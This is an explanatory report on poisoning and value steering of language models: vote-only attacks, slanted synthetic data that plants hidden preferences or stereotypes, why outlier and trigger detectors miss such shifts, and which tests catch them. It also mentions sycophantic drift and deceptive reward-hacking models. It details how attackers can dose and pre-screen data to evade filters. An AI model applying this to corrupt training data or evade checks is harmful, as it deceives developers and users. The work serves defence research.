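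Simulated users are also an imperfect substitute for people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their human experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones and rewarded sycophancy about as much. But they picked a participant's favourite model only about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and they flattered the chatbot far more than people did. The simulated studies are therefore better evidence of the general direction in which approval pushes a model than of how the model would treat a particular minority of users.

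### Attacks with nothing but prompts and votes

In all these cases the feedback was sincere, or a simulation of sincere feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied dishonest votes in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attackers have ordinary accounts and can choose a prompt and vote on the answer, but the model writes the answer.

The attack works because a model's answers vary. An attacker sets up the conversation so that the model sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants, and approves that answer when it appears. Training on this feedback makes the answer more likely, and the change can carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

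Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, mostly with KTO. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The researchers assembled the votes themselves and submitted none to a commercial service. They then tested the model with open-ended questions and with questions that offered a true and a false answer.

| What the votes favoured | Wrong choice between two answers | Open-ended answers |
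|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | Little or no effect |
| Fake financial news | 34% before, about 81% after | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% insecure |
| Facts about an invented animal, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability, so an accuracy check would have missed them. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers were not limited to votes and put false claims directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood 97 per cent of the time, but its score on a short general-knowledge benchmark fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. In the vote-only attack on the invented animal, the score stayed at around 60 per cent.

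The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, as it did for Souly's backdoors. A hundred votes for fake news among 10,000 ordinary examples still led the model to choose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to cancel them. A company with hundreds of millions of users may collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and the experiment didn't test that scale.

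The results are less alarming for open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. False claims rarely appeared in those answers at the standard doses, but they appeared in 16 per cent of answers in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. The researchers call the effects of DPO and KTO comparable, but the figures of 11 and 51 per cent are far apart.

A model can learn to prefer an answer while almost never giving it. If DPO makes the preferred answer a thousand times more likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, m rises by almost 7, but the model still almost never writes that answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap in an experiment where 10 per cent of the preference pairs trained models to speak negatively of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the preference, but it carried over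 only partly into the answers they wrote.

Insecure code was the exception in Hillel's study. The researchers' explanation is that Zephyr could already write insecure code, so the votes only had to make an existing behavior more common, whereas the invented animal was new to it. Any chatbot can already flatter, too. By this reasoning, votes should shift a disposition more easily than they implant a fact, which fits the GPT-4o episode. But Hillel and colleagues implanted facts and code, not values. They tested the models on the implanted content and on general knowledge, so their results don't show whether the insecure-code model also became careless or malicious on other subjects.

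*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggests that reward models may be easier to corrupt than chatbots. Training on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single subject raised one reward model's preference for harmful answers from zero to 86–97 per cent on seven other subjects. When the researchers used the same pairs to train chatbots with DPO, none of 800 answers to Betley-style questions was misaligned.

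A corrupted reward model could still pass its preference on to the chatbot, because the chatbot is trained to earn high scores from it. OpenAI's deliberately bad graders made reasoning models broadly misaligned in this way. Together, the two findings suggest a possible way for user votes to change a model's values, but they come from separate experiments, and in the first the harmful pairs were not diluted by a large pool of honest ratings.

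### Deliberate steering of a deployed model

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Attacker" means that somebody in the scenario tries to change the model on purpose.

| Case | Source of the feedback | What changed | Attacker | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Real users, among other signals | Sycophancy in general | No | Yes |
| Jackson and colleagues | Real users | Habits in one kind of work | No | Yes |
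| Kirk and colleagues | Research participants | Sycophancy and companionship | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Manipulation and deception | No | No |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | Misleading messages in the trained task | No | No |
| Hillel and colleagues | Simulated attackers among ordinary raters | False claims and insecure code | Yes | No |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Poisoned preference pairs | Hostility to AI when the subject comes up | Yes | No |

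The deployed models changed without an attacker, while the attacks took place in laboratories and targeted particular content. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains models directly on users' next messages in a conversation, mentions the risk that users of such systems might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time, but doesn't report an instance.

An attacker would face obstacles that the experiments leave out. Outsiders don't know which ratings a company trains on, how much weight it gives them or when the next update will come. The change must also last. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o shift within days by restoring an older model, and the next round of feedback in a system like Cursor's could push the model back within hours. Such frequent updates might also help an attacker, who could see the effect of one batch of votes before casting the next.

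Coordinated users who wanted a chatbot to flatter people more, or to side more often with one political party, could hold ordinary conversations and vote for the answers that already leaned that way. Unlike the attackers in Hillel's study, they wouldn't need to draw out unusual answers and approve them. Each vote would look like an honest opinion, and some would be honest.

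## Why can detectors built for classic poisoning miss a shift in values?

Detectors for classic poisoning look for odd training examples, a small group of outliers, a trigger, or a loss of accuracy. A shift in values can happen without any of these. The data that causes it can be fluent, correct and free of triggers, and it can make up most or all of the training set.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that detecting backdoors without assuming anything about the attacker is impossible, except when the data can take very few distinct values. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature unless the defender knows something about the structure of the data. The paper's own detector assumes that the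 backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. That is reasonable for a code word that always precedes an insult, but much less so for a mild preference for one oven supplier, which is a naturally occurring feature of the shop's commission-era chats.

### Examples that look harmless one by one

To test defences, Draganov and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to give short answers, using data that somebody has tampered with. They told a model to admire a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Reagan or the UK), had it answer tens of thousands of everyday requests, and removed every answer with a detectable hint of the target. They did this with two writer models, then fine-tuned four models, including those two, on the remaining answers. Over 32 training runs, the models named the target as their favourite 51 per cent of the time on average, but they almost never did so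 after training on clean data.

The method builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. In 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a model that favored owls generated strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. This worked only when the two models had the same base model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and hidden loyalties, treats this as a general rule and advises developers to be especially careful with data generated by the model being trained. But Draganov's data from Google's Gemma-3 also shifted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a developer who followed this advice could miss poisoned data that came from a different model.

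The team tested two filters on the data. A word-frequency filter removes examples containing words far more common in the data than in a reference dataset, and a judge model reads every example. In the basic version, the defender knows nothing about the attack. In the informed version, the word filter compares the data with a clean copy of the same dataset, and the judge has a full description of the attack and its target.

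| Dataset | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor, basic filters | 100% of poisoned examples | 100% of poisoned examples |
| Four slanted datasets, basic filters | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Four slanted datasets, informed filters | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| Clean dataset, basic filters | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Most of the flags on the slanted data are probably false alarms. The basic judge flagged more of the clean dataset than of any slanted one, and the word filter flagged things like code formatting. The informed judge found some faint hints, though. It flagged an answer in the pro-UK data that gave tea and rain as two examples of a liquid, and a forecast of sunshine in Los Angeles in the pro-Reagan data.

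Removing the flagged examples made little difference. After the informed judge had filtered the data, the models still named the target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the team deleted a random tenth of the examples. Paraphrasing every answer with another model reduced the figure to 36 per cent. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. For GPT-4.1 Mini with Reagan as the target, paraphrasing cut the rate from 78 to 24 per cent, though this was still far from eliminating the effect.

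The judge failed partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to clean the data, discarding anything it rated as even slightly favourable to the target. A different judge might find more, but a real attacker could also screen the data with whatever judge a defender was likely to use. The researchers didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

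*AI Integrity* recommends planting known malicious examples to check that a filter works. Draganov's word filter and judge would both have passed this check on standard backdoor data, since they caught all of it. The check shows only that a filter can catch the kind of poison the defender planted.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes defences that instead act during training, by limiting the influence of examples with a high loss. These methods suit false labels, which are hard for a model to predict. A short, correct answer about camping equipment should have a normal loss even if its author admired Stalin.

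Classic poisoning can also be hard to spot. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, sharply reduced the performance of simulated robots with false training data whose errors stayed close to the model's ordinary prediction errors. Value-level steering has an advantage in avoiding detection because its examples needn't contain any errors.

Attacks that plant hidden preferences do not work reliably. Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures as targets, and only 11 gained 10 percentage points or more, even in the largest model. The models shifted most readily towards people they already tended to favour, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela.

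### Poison without outliers

A spectral test can find poison only if the poisoned examples stretch the data in one direction. To see when they do, suppose that clean examples have average activations μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the activations vary in each direction. Poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data. They vary in the same way, but their average is μ + Δ. The overall average is then μ + εΔ, so the poisoned group is centred (1 − ε)Δ away from it and the clean group −εΔ away. Weighting each group by its share gives the covariance of the whole dataset:

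Σ + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ + (1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ = Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The variance along Δ therefore rises by ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². The test detects the poison only if this increase stands out against the natural variance. The table gives three cases, in units where the largest natural variance in any direction is 1. Its last two columns give the squared distance of each group's centre from the overall average, because that is how the test scores examples.

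| Poison share ε | Squared shift, \|Δ\|² | Added variance | Poisoned group, squared distance | Clean group, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 1.9 | 36.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | any size | 0 | 0 | no clean examples |

The 5 per cent case resembles a classic backdoor. The added variance is nearly twice the largest natural variance, so the direction of greatest variance shifts towards Δ, and the poisoned examples score far higher than the clean ones.

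When half the data are shifted and the shift is small, the added variance is only half the largest natural variance. If the largest natural variance is 1 and the natural variance along Δ is 0.2, the total along Δ is 0.7, so the test would pick another direction. Even if it picked Δ, both groups would lie equally far from the average and get about the same scores. Activation clustering has a similar problem when it uses cluster size to flag poisoning, because clean data usually split evenly too.

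At 100 per cent, nothing stands out. The whole dataset has moved, and subtracting the average removes the shift.

Poisoning a large share of the data does not by itself hide the poison, because ε(1 − ε) is largest when ε is one half. If the shift were also large, the data would form two obvious clusters, but the defender couldn't tell from the test which one was poisoned. When more than half the data is poisoned, the test gives the clean examples the higher scores. Suppose 6,000 of the shop's 10,000 chats date from the commission period and differ clearly from the rest. The 4,000 fair chats then lie farther from the average, so a defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples would delete the fair ones first.

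A small shift can defeat the test even when the poison is a minority. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) added 100 poisoned images to a category, and these images had neither the visible marks nor the false labels of BadNets. When the spectral test was run on that category and allowed to flag 135 images, it flagged none of the poisoned ones in most experiments and nearly half at best. The paper attributes this to the poisoned and clean images having very similar activations.

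Value-level steering may produce smaller shifts than a backdoor does. Tran and colleagues argue that a classifier has an incentive to amplify a backdoor's signal, because the trigger alone strongly indicates the label. In slanted data, no single feature is so useful for predicting the answer. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of the shifts.

Draganov and colleagues also filtered their data with outlier tests, including activation clustering, spectral signatures, and SPECTRE, a later version of the spectral test that uses robust statistics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the data that remained after each test. After the spectral test, the model named its target between 36 and 78 per cent of the time, depending on the target, the same range as after deleting a random tenth of the data. The range was 30 to 64 per cent after activation clustering and 36 to 82 per cent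 after SPECTRE.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Every example in the datasets was slanted, so the failure follows from the derivation above. The team also took the activations from a separate sentence-embedding model. The original methods use the model trained on the suspect data, whose activations may amplify the signal. The experiment does not show whether an outlier test on that model's activations would find slanted examples that made up 5 per cent of a dataset.

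Draganov's "poison classifier" is more informative because it doesn't depend on outliers. The team trained a small model on labelled examples of all four slants and of clean data, an advantage no real defender would have. It identified the right category about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three still succeeded between 34 and 56 per cent of the time. So the individual examples contain a signal, but it is usually too weak to classify them reliably.

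### No trigger to recover

Trigger reconstruction relies on comparing inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour with inputs that don't. If the shop's assistant favours one supplier in every conversation, adding a candidate word makes no difference, so a look-up would rank the candidates almost at random. A high rate of favouritism for every token is itself a warning, but the defender would see it only after choosing to measure favouritism towards that supplier.

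ConfGuard, the run-time monitor, would also find nothing, because it looks for memorised output, and an assistant that recommends the same oven in many different wordings doesn't produce any.

A steered model can also have a trigger that isn't a fixed string. In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues used a 50,000-example dataset in which half the examples paired a request showing a faint fondness for Reagan with an answer showing a faint fondness for Catholicism. The fine-tuned models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan and, to a lesser extent, when it mentioned the United States. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this effect. A token look-up might still find the word "Reagan", but only if the defender thought to measure the model's opinion of religions.

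### Accuracy that barely changes

The clearest case against accuracy checks comes from Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They weakened a model's safety training, told it to treat a stereotype about religion, race, poverty or gender as fact, and had it write stories and computer code. They then removed every text that referred to the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned ordinary models on the rest.

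They measured the result with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people probably committed a crime. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (S − A) / (S + A),

where S is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and A the number that go against it. For example, a model that names a group in 60 per cent of its answers, and follows the stereotype in 80 per cent of those, scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

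Training on the stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. These averages use the best result for each model and stereotype at any stage of training, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect. The change was fairly specific. In one comparison, Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average for other religious groups fell by 3. The disposition was narrower than general flattery or malice, but it appeared in open-ended answers as well as in the multiple-choice test.

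By contrast, the models' scores in science, school mathematics and programming moved by at most 0.12 percentage points, according to Cho and colleagues. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have noticed nothing. However, the unit is open to some doubt. The programming benchmark, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 problems, so one extra mistake changes a score by at least 0.1 points. The reported changes of 0.03 to 0.05 points must therefore be averages over several models. If the figures were fractions instead, the largest would be a fall of 12 points, which a developer would notice.

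Safety filters did no better than the benchmarks. The team ran two guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, on about 30,000 of the training examples. The two models raised 510 flags, none for the planted stereotype. Most of the flagged stories just had dark themes, but a few showed that something was wrong with the model that wrote them. For example, when asked for help with a three-line poem about nature, it recommended Hitler's landscape paintings for inspiration. A person who read the flagged stories might have become suspicious of the whole batch.

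The stereotypes spread only under certain conditions. Stories written by a model with intact safety training reduced bias, and mathematics data had no meaningful effect, probably because worked solutions leave little room for variation. Data from a different model family usually spread the stereotypes less effectively, and for OLMo it lowered the average score.

Draganov's experiments provide some evidence in favour of accuracy checks, although the team gives it little emphasis. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, all 16 models fine-tuned on slanted data from Gemma-3 scored lower than models fine-tuned on clean data from the same source. The Gemma-3 student scored 43 per cent after clean data and between 9 and 27 per cent after slanted data. The gaps were generally smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the data, and a few slanted models matched or beat the clean ones. Perhaps a weaker model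 writes worse answers when it also has to focus on admiring Stalin. To notice the drop, a developer would need a model trained on clean data for comparison, and without one might blame a low score on the training in brevity.

Checking answers against outside knowledge has similar limits. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes systems that compare a model's output with sources such as medical databases and flag implausible claims. These could catch a wrong warranty period, but not an assistant that says only true things about one supplier's ovens and leaves out the other brands.

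### How much poison each kind needs

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors needed a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, even as the training set grew. For hidden preferences, the share of slanted examples seemed to matter more than the count. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 slanted examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 slanted mixed with 6,000 clean, and both mixtures were 40 per cent slanted.

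That comparison covers only a doubling, in one model and for one target, whereas Souly's pretraining sets differed more than twentyfold in size. The kind of request also mattered. Five thousand slanted answers to open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", made the model name the target more than half the time, but with the same number of answers to narrower requests, the rate stayed below 20 per cent.

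OpenAI's experiments with bad advice can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad, but the dataset was always 6,000 examples, so share and number rose together. Graham's political experiment is better evidence that share matters, because adding an equal amount of general data, with the slanted answers unchanged, roughly halved the shift in the left-leaning model.

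As with bad advice, the likely reason is that fair answers to ordinary requests counteract a general slant, while little in clean data counteracts a backdoor.

If value-level steering depends on the share of poisoned examples, it would be hard for an outsider to carry out. In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, a backdoor might need a few hundred, while a 40 per cent share would be 40,000. An outsider could hardly supply that many, but a company that sells ready-made training data could supply the whole set, which would then have no clean majority for an outlier test to use. Both Draganov's and Cho's experiments assume an attacker in roughly this position.

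Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a small file can make a few examples a large share of the fine-tuning data, by accident or on purpose. Cho and colleagues cite earlier attacks that needed as few as 10 to 100 malicious examples to weaken a model's safety training. In one of them, by Qi and colleagues, the ten examples were the whole fine-tuning set, as were the 50 workplace-policy answers in Graham's study.

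Other results show that a large share isn't always necessary, at least when the rest of the data contain little about the subject. Chen, He and colleagues shifted a model's politics with a share of about 2 per cent, and in Hillel's experiment about 1 per cent was enough to make a model prefer fake news.

Outlier tests would probably miss a faint slant at these smaller doses, because it would fall well short of the shift needed to stand out. For the added variance to match the largest natural variance, |Δ|² must reach 1/(ε(1 − ε)). That is about 51 at a 2 per cent share, or a shift of roughly seven standard deviations, and about 101 at 1 per cent, or ten standard deviations. However, these particular examples openly discussed politics or repeated a false story, so a filter for those subjects could have found them.

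None of these experiments planted a broad disposition using harmless-looking examples that made up only a few per cent of the data. Draganov's effect weakened as the team added clean data, so a defender could also dilute suspect data with data from a trusted source, though getting enough of it is difficult.

### What a well-informed defender can still catch

Draganov's informed judge failed on the team's own data, but it flagged every poisoned example, with almost no false alarms, in two other datasets that change a model through generalisation. One consisted of facts that together hint at Hitler, and a model trained on them takes on his persona. The other concerned Israeli dishes. The word filter with a clean reference caught all of the Hitler data but none of the dishes data. The team also hid coded messages in 1,035 ordinary quiz answers and gave a judge the codebook. The judge removed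 all of them and kept all 1,035 clean answers.

In each case, the defender had the great advantage of knowing what to look for. Still, the results show that training data can look innocent to an uninformed reader and contain evidence that an informed one can use. Draganov's data seem to be an unusually hard case, partly because the team had already removed everything an informed judge could find.

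A defender can also compare the data with a reference. Comparing word counts wasn't enough in Draganov's experiment, even with a clean copy of the same dataset. Cho and colleagues had more success by comparing probabilities. They take a sentence that states the suspected stereotype and measure how much more likely each training answer becomes when a model reads that sentence first:

w = log p(answer | request, sentence) − log p(answer | request)

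They average w over the dataset and do the same with 20 neutral sentences of the same form, such as a remark about volcanoes. If the neutral averages have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

z = (average w for the suspected sentence − m) / s,

and they flag the dataset if z exceeds 3. With invented numbers, if the stereotype raised the log-probability by 0.05 on average and the neutral sentences raised it by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.006, z would be 5.

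The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype, and it generally did better where the bias had transferred more strongly. This is encouraging because the slants it misses tend to do less harm. The test can catch bias that item-by-item filters miss because a tiny shift in each answer adds up over thousands of answers.

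The method works only if the scoring model matches the one that wrote the data. With a scoring model from another family, neutral datasets reached z-scores as high as 6.15. A company that buys data of unknown origin may not know which model to use.

The defender must also guess the slant in advance. By Cho's calculation, a clean dataset has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold for any one sentence. A defender who tried 1,000 possible slants could therefore expect up to five false alarms from clean data.

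Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, so in principle it could trace a suspicious preference back to the examples that caused it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably.

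## Which tests do reveal a shift in values?

Tests of the trained model have revealed shifts in values, and so have tests that judge training data by a model's activations instead of by the text alone. One measurement rose before the model's answers visibly changed. In nearly every case, however, the researchers already knew which shift they were looking for, and most tests also needed an unaltered model for comparison.

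### A feature that rises early

In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on mixtures of good and bad health advice or code caused broad misalignment only when at least a quarter of the examples were bad. The toxic persona feature, which responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, was already substantially more active in both subjects when 5 per cent of the examples were bad (300 of 6,000), although the misalignment score was still zero.

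Once someone has found the feature, the tester only has to compare its average activation before and after fine-tuning. Among the models the team examined, the change on a single question was enough to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

It is less clear what the early rise means. The change may have been too weak to affect any answer, or the model may already have been misbehaving in situations that the 44 questions didn't cover. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the second reading in *Conditional misalignment*. Models they fine-tuned on a mixture with only 5 per cent insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format their replies as Python strings, a format that resembled the training data. But they didn't measure the toxic persona feature, and they mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat, whereas OpenAI mixed it with secure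 code.

The feature was also useful in a case it wasn't chosen for. The GPT-4o trained on reward hacking scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive in others, and the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice. The feature stayed inactive in the models trained on human-written data, some of which gave incoherent and occasionally harmful answers. That may be the correct result, because the team thinks those models had a different problem, but a developer who monitored only this feature would have had no warning of it.

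The team found the feature using questions known to draw out the bad behaviour. They then tried the first step of the search without those questions, ranking features only by how much their activation changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor who read those 100 might well become suspicious, even without knowing what to expect.

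This would take some judgement, however. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models and found that most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment. The size of a feature's increase also didn't predict whether strengthening it would cause misalignment. The OpenAI team notes that its own case was fairly easy because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was prominent. After longer training, a model's activations may have changed too much for the same feature dictionary to describe them.

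### An exploratory test at low doses

A small exploratory replication on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters found a similar gap between activations and answers. The models were fine-tuned on medical advice, of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent was bad. The replication measured the cosine distance between each model's activations and those of a model trained only on good advice, using the same prompts for both, rather than tracking one feature. With 5 per cent bad advice, the distance was already 28 per cent of its value with 100 per cent bad advice, and with 10 per cent it was 45 per cent.

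Judge models read the answers to open-ended questions and flagged a meaningful share of them only when all the advice was bad. An AI agent then rewrote the questions over many rounds to make them more revealing, which lowered the threshold to 50 per cent bad advice. The better questions tended to offer specific options, raise the stakes, or suggest that some precaution made a risky choice acceptable.

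These results come from two small models, one subject and a very small computing budget, so they need repeating. Distance also reflects any change, good or bad, and two models trained on slightly different good advice would differ somewhat. Without knowing how much, a tester can't tell whether 28 per cent is alarming or partly noise, although the rise from one dose to the next suggests that the bad advice caused much of the difference.

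### Persona vectors

A second way to use activations is to start from a trait instead of a finished model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that needs only the trait's name and a description of it:

1. The system writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as flattering and frank answers.
2. It records the model's activations during both kinds of answer and averages each set.
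3. It subtracts one average from the other. The result is the persona vector, v = ā(with the trait) − ā(without it).
4. To check the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activations and see whether the trait appears. Adding the sycophancy vector, for example, made the model flatter its users.

The vector can then screen training data before any training takes place. For each request in the dataset, the tester compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself, and measures how far the two differ along v:

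projection difference = average of [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v / ‖v‖

Here a(·) is the model's average activation on an answer. A positive result means training on the data should push the model towards the trait. The model's own answers serve as a baseline because some subjects activate the vector whatever anyone says about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two batches of the shop's chats both average 2.1 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own answers would average 1.3 on the first batch and 2.0 on the second, the differences are 0.8 and 0.1. Only the first batch is likely to make the model more flattering, and the second may average 2.1 because it contains many thank-you messages.

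The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up false information). It predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. One dataset contained only wrong answers to math questions, yet training on it increased all three traits.

They also applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Training on the samples with the highest projection difference for a trait produced more of that trait than training on random samples, and the lowest-scoring samples usually produced less. This held even after a judge model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Among the samples the judge missed, requests for romantic or sexual role play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination. The second finding makes sense because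 a model that answers a vague question without asking for details has to invent some of them.

Persona vectors have one practical advantage for developers over Cho's test for hidden stereotypes. Cho's test works only if the scoring model matches the one that wrote the data, whereas persona vectors use the model about to be trained, which the developer always has. Both methods require the tester to guess the trait. The shop could screen its chats for sycophancy and find nothing, because favouring one supplier is a different trait and nobody had built a vector for it. A tester also can't safely reuse a direction taken from one set of bad data, since such directions often fail on another.

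Even a vector for the right preference might miss data like that of Draganov and colleagues. In one experiment, they computed a direction for the target preference by a similar subtraction, using 500 prompts, and had a model write 10,000 answers while they strengthened that direction. The answers openly expressed the preference, and the team didn't filter them. Yet in most settings, models trained on them named the target or something close to it less than 20 per cent of the time. That is less often than after training on the subtler answers of a model that had simply been told to love the target. The team calls this result confusing, and it suggests that the direction that makes a model express a preference may not be what passes the preference on. If so, projecting training data onto that direction could give a low score to data that does pass it on. This remains a guess, because the experiment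 used the direction to write data, not to screen it.

### Tracing a bad character back to web pages

Vetter and colleagues used features to investigate what kind of text may have taught a model its bad characters. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four models on bad advice in medicine, law or security, and a second copy on good advice in the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come from the subject alone. They selected 126 features that looked relevant and strengthened each one in a well-behaved model, and 25 of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice.

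They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated 23 of these features on average. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, sarcastic opinion pieces, and pages about getting round restrictions. The features seem to identify influential text, because fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature raised that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases.

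A raised feature didn't necessarily mean bad behaviour, though. For three of the features, the team turned the human-written pages into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned on them. The highest misalignment rate in the fine-tuned models' answers was 4.6 per cent, and 32 per cent of answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 per cent, with fewer than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random pages produced 4.0 per cent misalignment under the same settings.

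So the content of the pages mattered, but so did the form, or perhaps the fact that a model had written the text. This may explain why Anthropic's screening worked on real conversations, in which a chatbot had written the answers. It also makes the method a poor filter for pretraining data at present. Deleting the top pages would remove political blogs, first-person accounts of abuse and the villains in novels, without proof that this would improve the models. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is correlational. They also had to use a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for the four models' pretraining data, which the developers haven't published.

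### Questioning the finished model

Someone who has neither the training data nor the model's activations can still ask it questions. Draganov and colleagues tried three such audits on the models they had made fond of Ronald Reagan:

- In direct questioning, they asked the model four things, including what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. GPT-5 then judged whether "something is off" in the answers.
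- In a pre-fill audit, they wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. GPT-5 judged the results in the same way. This works only on models that let the tester write part of the reply, which ruled out GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.
- Petri, an automated auditing tool, uses one language model to question the suspect model over several turns and another to score the conversation from 0 to 10.

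They repeated the audits on models with a backdoor, which favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

| Audit | Steered models | Clean Gemma-3 | Backdoored models | Clean Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, judged "off" | 100% for all four | 30% | 0% to 80% | 10% |
| Pre-fill, judged "off" | 60% and 100% | 40% | 50% and 10% | 40% |
| Petri, "needs attention" score, default instructions | 6.2 to 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 to 7.8 | 6.4 |

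Direct questioning clearly did best on the steered models, but the judge often flagged them without identifying the problem. It recognised the steering in 10 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1, 30 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, 60 per cent for Gemma-3 and none for OLMo-2. It never mentioned Reagan for GPT-4.1 Mini or OLMo-2.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The only control was a clean Gemma-3, which the judge flagged 30 per cent of the time in one set of runs and 10 per cent in the other, and there was no clean GPT-4.1 or OLMo-2 for comparison. The judge's printed instructions describe the model under audit as Gemma-3. If the team used them unchanged for GPT-4.1, a harmless remark about loyalty to OpenAI could have looked suspicious to the judge.

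Petri barely separated the steered models from the clean one, which itself scored 6.4. A custom instruction to look for favouritism towards people, countries or ideologies didn't help much. With it, the steered Gemma-3 scored 2.2 on a separate scale for unusually positive sentiment, and every other model, clean or steered, scored 1.0 or 1.1. Petri's default instructions tell it to look for secrets and quirks, and a fondness for a past president may never come up unless somebody asks about favourites. The direct questions were about favourites, which probably explains much of their success.

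### Questions that resemble the training data

Dubiński and colleagues found an easy way to make behavioural tests more sensitive: make the questions resemble the suspect data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked eight of Betley's questions with and without an instruction to answer in a template formatted as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
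|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

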